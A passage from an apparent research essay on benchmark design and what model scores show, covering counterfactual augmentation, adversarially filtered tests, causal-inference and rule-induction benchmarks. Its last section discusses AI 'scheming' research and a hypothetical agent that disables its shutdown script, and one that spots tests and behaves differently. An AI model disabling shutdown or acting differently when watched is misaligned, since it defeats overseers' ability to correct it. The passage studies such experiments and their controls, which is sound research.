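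The value of an edited dataset also depends on which model is trained on it. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, and found that training on edited data made almost no difference to BERT's score (60.2 percent, against 59.7 with ordinary data) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text and could probably learn more from ordinary pairs. People also often created contradictions by adding a word such as "not", so models trained on the edits relied even more on negation as a sign of contradiction. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes worse results on challenge examples.

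Automatic editing makes counterexamples easier to produce, but someone still has to choose which shortcuts to counter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to one label in a dataset, then has a language model rewrite first sentences so that each phrase also appears with another label. These counterexamples target that dataset's shortcuts, so another dataset would need its own list of phrases.

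An automatic edit can also change more than the designer intended. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), language models write better or worse versions of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers for use in training other models. If more accurate versions also tend to be longer, a reward model that prefers longer answers will fit the new pairs. The method therefore adds pairs labeled as ties, such as two answers matched with an unrelated question, where neither answer's accuracy helps. A model that prefers longer answers gets these pairs wrong. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show more generally that if an automatic editor has to guess the context an input came from and always picks the most likely one, its edits may not make a model ignore the misleading features.

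Some methods choose what to edit by identifying the words a trained model relies on. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checked whether four models relied on the same words by listing the five most important words for each model's decisions about film reviews. On the longer reviews, all four models shared only 7 to 9 percent of the words, although overlap between smaller groups of models was 75 to 81 percent. Edits based on one model's words may therefore miss another model's shortcuts.

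CoBA addresses this with a vote among several models. If most of them rely on a word, CoBA treats it as relevant to the label and changes the part of the text that contains it. If only a minority do, CoBA treats the word as a possible shortcut and keeps it while the label changes. This method did better than earlier ones in most of the paper's comparisons. But models trained on the same data can share a shortcut, as the four models that failed HANS did, and the vote would then count that shortcut as relevant.

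### Test items collected against one model

Evaluators sometimes build a test from one model's mistakes. In each of the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote sentence pairs to fool a new model. Pairs the model got right went into the training set, and the test set contained only verified pairs it got wrong.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that examples a model gets wrong are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 candidate questions correctly, and model B answers 60 correctly but makes none of A's mistakes. A test built from A's 20 mistakes gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 100 percent, although B is the worse model. The test also leaves out every skill that A has mastered, so it cannot show that B lacks some of them.

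Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect by using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary to filter four existing test sets. For each adversary, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the items that most of the classifiers got right. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on MNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest adversary.

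The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Part of this may be noise, because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few items could reorder the models. But noise would not explain why models did especially badly when they shared a pretrained base with the adversary. The filter also favored items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the added difficulty came from questions without a clear answer.

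Items can also go out of date. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) recounts that SWAG, a multiple-choice test filtered against the models of its time, was hard for most of them in 2018, but BERT soon did well on it. Its successor, HellaSwag, was filtered against stronger models, in effect repeating the audit for new models. The practice continues in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which drew its candidate image questions from GPT-4o's errors but then also tested the accepted questions on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max.

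### When additions do transfer

Added counterexamples can still be useful against models or rules other than the one that prompted them, especially when they exploit a weakness that many learners share or when they cover a wide range of cases.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) introduced the misleading-sentence test that Geiger describes and compared two ways of adding misleading text to a passage. AddSent adds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. AddAny searches for any string of words that makes a particular model fail. AddSent passages made to fool one model usually fooled the others too, while AddAny passages fooled other models less often. Many models trained on the same task learn to rely on resemblance to the question, which AddSent exploits, whereas an AddAny string may exploit a quirk of one network.

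Edited training data can also transfer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Joshi and He replaced about 7 percent of the training examples with edited ones. Training on word swaps raised accuracy from 65.8 to 77.4 percent on word swaps, from 69.0 to 80.8 on replaced phrases, and from 61.0 to 70.8 on changed numbers. Training on negation edits carried over much less, and slightly lowered the scores on word swaps and replaced phrases. With sentence pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples.

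Repeatedly collecting data against an updated model can help too. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compared three ways of collecting training data over 20 rounds: against a model updated after each round, against a fixed model, and without an adversary. On a test set curated by experts, training on data collected against the updated model gave the best results, followed by data collected against the fixed model. On other test sets, all three methods gave about the same accuracy, no better than the starting model's. Results can also depend on both the model used to collect the data and the model trained on it, as they did in earlier work recounted in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021).

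In ReplaySCM, the worlds that Batzoglou added for coverage reduced the rivals of both the symbolic search program and the bnlearn-based program. Among problems that the symbolic program solved both before and after the addition, its rivals fell from 30 to 14 when the order was revealed and from 25 to 14 when it was hidden.

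## From a score to a claim about the model's inference

Suppose a model solves one of ReplaySCM's finished problems, and an evaluator concludes that it worked out the causal system from the evidence. The full argument is:

1. The answer reproduces every training world.
2. The training worlds cover the local input patterns.
3. Searches found no rival that fits those worlds.
4. The answer also reproduces the held-out worlds.
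5. Therefore, the answer behaves like the intended system on every possible input.
6. Therefore, the model inferred the intended system.

### What each premise adds

Fitting the training worlds eliminates every hypothesis that a training row contradicts. Coverage eliminates rival hypotheses that fail on some small local pattern, including rivals nobody has thought of. A search that finds no rivals makes rivals of the kind it can find less likely. The held-out worlds test the answer under new interventions, so they can expose a rival that the other checks did not eliminate.

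The held-out worlds are weak evidence by themselves. Batzoglou also tested the nine language models on two larger collections of 250 problems, without the worlds added for coverage or the audit. Converting the published percentages into counts gives:

| | Order revealed | Order hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reproduced every training and held-out world | 372 | 223 |
| Of these, the intended system | 308 | 151 |
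| Of these, a wrong system | 64 (17%) | 72 (32%) |

An evaluator who concluded from a perfect score alone that the model behaves like the intended system would have been wrong in about a sixth of cases when the order was revealed and a third when it was hidden.

ReplaySCM can establish step 5 more directly because the evaluator knows the intended mechanisms and can compare them with the submitted ones on every input pattern. This comparison shows whether the answer is right without coverage or searches, but both still matter for the claim that the model inferred it. In the earlier example, a learner who had seen only six of the eight patterns could choose OR over XOR only by bias or luck, while seeing all eight would give it enough evidence to settle the answer.

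### Perfect scores that the audit helped to produce

After the audit, every fitting answer passed the held-out worlds. A critic can object that Batzoglou had added worlds until no known rival fitted, so we can learn little about the models from this result. If the intended system were the only one that fitted, every fitting answer from a program that wrote random causal systems would also pass.

The objection is correct about the models, but the pass rate is still some evidence about the problems. Batzoglou did not use held-out scores to choose the added worlds, and none of those worlds used a held-out intervention. If the audit had missed a rival that models tend to submit, that rival could have failed in a held-out world and revealed the omission.

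The number of intended systems found, compared earlier across the three levels, is a better measure of the models.

### Why a model may fail to fit

A model may understand the task but fail to find the answer among a huge number of possibilities. So an evaluator also can't conclude that a model reasons poorly about causes just because its answer doesn't fit the training worlds.

In the larger revealed-order collection, the bnlearn-based program fitted 99.6 percent of problems, the symbolic search program 98 percent, and GPT-5.4 61 percent. The programs follow fixed search procedures, and the last stage of the bnlearn-based one can run for up to 600 seconds per problem. The models had no tools, so they had to do any search in their own reasoning.

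An exact fit is also a strict standard. A model that gets each of seven mechanisms right 90 percent of the time will get all seven right only 48 percent of the time if its errors are independent. In the hidden-order collection, GPT-5.4 got 69 percent of individual mechanisms right but got every mechanism right in only 19 percent of problems.

GPT-5.4's main difficulty there was choosing the inputs. It found the right inputs for every variable in 28 percent of problems, and in 96 percent of those it fitted all the training worlds. These may have been the easier problems, but the result suggests that it could usually write a fitting formula once it had the right inputs.

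The scores do not separate poor causal reasoning from limited search. A defender of the original conclusion can fairly reply that working out which variables affect which is what causal reasoning means here, but that step also requires the most search, since seven computed variables have 5,040 possible orders. Giving the models a tool for running code would help separate the two explanations, because it should reduce errors from limited search much more than errors from misunderstanding interventions.

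Long prompts are another possible cause, which the repeated worlds suggested earlier could test. Formatting is easier to rule out. Kimi K2 Thinking followed the output instructions exactly in only 5 percent of its answers to the larger revealed-order collection, but Batzoglou's program extracted a usable answer from 97 percent. Formatting can matter more on other tests. When Beger and colleagues accepted grids in other formats, Claude Sonnet 4's score on their colored-grid puzzles rose from 60.2 to 72.5 percent.

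### Shorter and longer formulas

When several rules fit, it is tempting to trust the simplest. Three of Batzoglou's case studies show why formula length is an unreliable guide. All three answers fitted every training world:

| | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4 |
| Symbols in the answer | 18 | 95 | 100 |
| Symbols in the intended system | 28 | 23 | 39 |
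| Held-out worlds reproduced | 3-input rule wrong: 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Held-out cells correct | 99.5% | 84.8% | 100% |

In Case 4, the intended mechanism for X2 is "X1 xor X4 xor (X4 and (X1 xor X4 xor X7))", which means that X2 copies X7 if X4 is 1 and copies X1 otherwise. GPT-5.4 submitted "X6 or X7". The two rules disagree on six of the sixteen patterns of X1, X4, X6 and X7, so none of those six can have occurred in a training row where X2 was scored. For example, X4 and X6 were never both 1 in those rows while X7 was 0. A held-out world that set X4 and X7 row by row produced that combination, and GPT-5.4's formula failed.

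The difference in length also depends on the language. The intended formula for X2 has nine symbols and GPT-5.4's has three. If the benchmark had an "if-then-else" operator, the intended rule would need only four.

Case 5 went wrong in the opposite direction. The intended mechanism for X1 is "X2 xor X5", and GPT-5.4 submitted "(X5 and not X2) or X6". For both to fit the scored training rows, X6 must have been 1 in every row where X2 was 1 and X5 was 0, and 0 in every row where X2 equaled X5. X6 could therefore replace the missing term, "X2 and not X5". The submitted formula failed on a held-out row with X2 = 0, X5 = 0 and X6 = 1, where it gives 1 instead of 0.

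Grok 4's answer in Case 6 was longer still and passed every test. Its mechanisms refer to 22 inputs in total, while those of the intended system refer to 19. If the extra inputs can change an output, the answer is a different hypothesis that the held-out worlds didn't rule out. Otherwise, it may be the intended system in a longer form. Batzoglou doesn't determine which is true, but comparing the mechanisms on every input would settle it.

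Three chosen examples cannot show that simplicity is useless on average. The symbolic search program provides a rough test because it tries formulas of up to eight symbols before allowing longer ones. In the larger revealed-order collection, 61 percent of its fitting answers passed every held-out world, compared with 56 percent for GPT-5.4 and 66 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is loose because the three systems fitted different sets of problems, but it gives no sign of a large advantage from starting with short formulas. This is unsurprising because the generator samples the intended formulas at random rather than choosing the shortest ones that fit.

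### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Many tests collect only a model's answers to particular questions, not its rule. Beger and colleagues asked for both. The 480 ConceptARC puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks for each concept and three test grids for each task. The models received the grids either as images or as text in which a number from 0 to 9 stood for each color. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups: intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, and incorrect. When four of them independently labeled the same 192 rules, pairs agreed about 85 percent of the time.

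The next table covers text puzzles with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. The human participants saw images.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 73% |
| Of these, with the intended rule | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Of these, with an unintended rule | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Of these, with an incorrect rule | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
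| Of these, with a rule nobody could classify | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

Excluding the unclassified rules, about 9 percent of humans' correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, still below o3's 27 percent. Among all model rules that fitted the demonstrations, whether or not the grid was right, about 30 percent were unintended on text tasks. The share reached 71 percent for puzzles about which shape is at the top or bottom of a stack.

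One weakness of the human comparison is that some of the models' unintended rules used the numbers that stood for colors, which people could not have used because they saw the colors instead. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by color number, and removed the first two. It fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong test grid, so the test grid served as a counterexample. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude's unintended rule chose the color that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. This rule gave the right answer and would have done so on the task's other test grids too, so none of them served as a counterexample.

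Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?" in two related sets of puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 scored 77 and 81 percent in two runs with numbers, but 63 and 67 percent with symbols. Rules based on numerical order would fail with symbols, but the unfamiliar format might also have made the puzzles harder. Shuffling which number stands for which color would be a cleaner test because it would keep the familiar format.

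Scores can also understate what a model inferred. When given the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 percent of them but produced the correct grid for only 29 percent, often because it misread the image. A single answer is also weak evidence of the kind of rule a model usually infers. Across three runs of 48 text puzzles, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55 percent of cases.

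### Which rule did the model need?

In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the gap mentioned earlier between prediction and identifying causal links looks like a clear case of a right answer without the right rule. An agent works in a simulated laboratory where a hidden causal system determines the properties of crystals, including their resonance frequency. The agent studies records of earlier crystals, may experiment on one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another. At each step it also writes down its current hypothesis, including causal links and an equation for frequency.

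With 20 records and no experiments, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort reached 92 percent accuracy but a link score of 0.471 out of 1. Every link it proposed was correct, but it proposed only about a third of the true ones, which helps explain the lower link score. Its equation for frequency had the right inputs and coefficients in every case, which helps explain the high accuracy.

The missing links were among the other properties, and the agent didn't need them. The equation has a base value and at most five coefficients, so six sufficiently varied records determine it when there is no noise. The 92 percent score therefore supports the claim that GPT-5.2 inferred the rule for frequency, but not the claim that it inferred the whole causal system.

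The opposite mismatch occurred when the same model received no records and ran three experiments on four-variable systems. It predicted every frequency correctly, but the coefficients in the equations it wrote down scored only 0.336. It could hardly have made those predictions without a working equation, so its written hypotheses were probably incomplete. An evaluator who relied on them would have underestimated what the model had inferred.

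A model may also give the right links without enough evidence to establish them. In the main four-variable test, GPT-5.2's links scored 0.963, although by Yang and colleagues' measure its experiments left an average of 3.62 causal graphs possible. That measure may overstate the ambiguity, since exact numerical equations can provide more information. But if several graphs did remain possible, the model's bias happened to favor the right one.

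Another reason for caution about failures is that the agents tended to stop early. Unsuccessful agents often submitted hypotheses that contradicted their own data, with about half of their experiments still unused. Some of GPT-5-mini's failures came from not checking its hypothesis against the data, since adding one step in which it did so raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48 to 60 percent.

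### Using a model to judge the rule

Reading rules by hand is slow. *A²RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort correct answers into three groups: "surface fitting", where the model states no valid general rule; "inferior rule", where the rule works but is too complicated or specific; and "true generalization", where the rule is the simplest and most general one.

In their example, the demonstrations map [1, 2] to [2, 4] and [3, 4] to [6, 8], and the test input is [5, 6]. They classify "double each element" as true generalization and "multiply the first element by 2, then the second by 2" as too specific. But both rules give the same output for every two-element list. The rules are different hypotheses only if the lists can be longer, so the classification may penalize the second rule for its wording rather than for a difference in behavior.

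For each task in the benchmark, a language model writes the rule as a program and writes a second program that reverses it. The task passes if the second program recovers every original input. Ma and colleagues prove that this check gives each task a unique solution, but their proof takes the rule as given and doesn't show that only this rule fits the examples.

The rival rule "double every element if the first is at most 4, and otherwise triple every element" would pass the same check. For lists of positive whole numbers, this rule is reversible because the first element of the output is at most 8 after doubling and at least 15 after tripling. It fits both demonstrations, but it turns [5, 6] into [15, 18] instead of [10, 12]. A third demonstration starting with a number above 4 would rule it out.

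Without such a demonstration, the only reason to prefer doubling is its simplicity. That is reasonable here, but a judge using the same reason could have approved GPT-5.4's "X6 or X7". Ma and colleagues compared samples of the classifications with human labels, which can show whether the judge agrees with people, but not whether the simplest rule was the intended one or whether the solver used the rule it stated.

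### What behavior can show about the process

Even a correct answer with a well-stated rule doesn't show how the model reached that answer. If "inferred" means that the model eliminated alternative hypotheses one by one, no collection of final answers can show that it did so.

Behavior can support the more modest claim that the evidence determined the model's answer. To test this, an evaluator could make pairs of problems that differ only in the rows that distinguish two rules. In the earlier table, the outputs for 1 1 0 and 1 1 1 are both 1, and the rule is OR. Changing both outputs to 0 makes the rule XOR. A model that answers OR to the first version and XOR to the second must be responding to those rows. If it answers OR to both, it is answering OR by default, which happens to be correct for the first version.

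ReplaySCM already rules out one alternative explanation for a model's right answers. Its generator assigns the names X1, X2 and so on to variables at random, so the model can't infer the causal order from the numbering. Paired problems would extend this approach from the names to the evidence. They still wouldn't show the steps the model takes from the evidence to the answer. To find those, researchers would need to look inside the network.

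### From rules to motives

Researchers make the same kind of argument about AI motives when they infer that a model has a certain goal because it behaves as if it did. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They see similar problems in work on scheming, including experiments without adequate control conditions.

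A famous anecdote about the chimpanzee Washoe shows why controls matter. She signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan on a lake. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have named the water and then the bird. Testing her with a swan on dry land would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

Now suppose an AI agent with a task to finish learns that a script will shut it down, and it disables the script. It might be avoiding shutdown, removing an obstacle to its task, or simply editing any script that the prompt draws attention to. Each version of the experiment below changes what the script does:

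| What the script would do | Avoids shutdown | Removes obstacles | Edits any prominent script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the agent down before the task is finished | Disables it | Disables it | Disables it |
| Shut the agent down after the task is finished | Disables it | Leaves it | Disables it |
| Stop another program that the task needs | Leaves it | Disables it | Disables it |
| Record the time in a log | Leaves it | Leaves it | Disables it |

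The first version cannot support one explanation over the others, even if the agent disables the script in every trial. The other three are controls that can separate the explanations. The agent's behavior will vary from trial to trial, so researchers would compare how often it disables the script in each version.

One reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that motives don't matter if the behavior is dangerous. An agent that disables its shutdown script is a problem under all three explanations, and a single well-documented case shows that it can happen. That is a good reason to report such cases before anyone has run the controls, but it doesn't justify a claim about motive. The motive affects what developers should do next. Telling the agent that shutdown takes priority over the task might be enough if it was removing obstacles, but not if it was avoiding shutdown.

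Another reply is that some researchers already use good controls. The secure and educational code in the insecure-code experiments served as controls, and so did the passable wall in Langosco and colleagues' game. These examples show that controlled tests of goals are possible, but that the resulting claims are much narrower. For example, the claim "the agent goes right even when there is no wall to stop it" predicts what the agent will do in new levels without any assumption about what it wants.

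Like other counterexamples, controls can only rule out explanations that predict a different result. If an agent recognized all four versions of the script experiment as tests and left every script alone, researchers could not tell whether it would do the same when it believed the shutdown was real.
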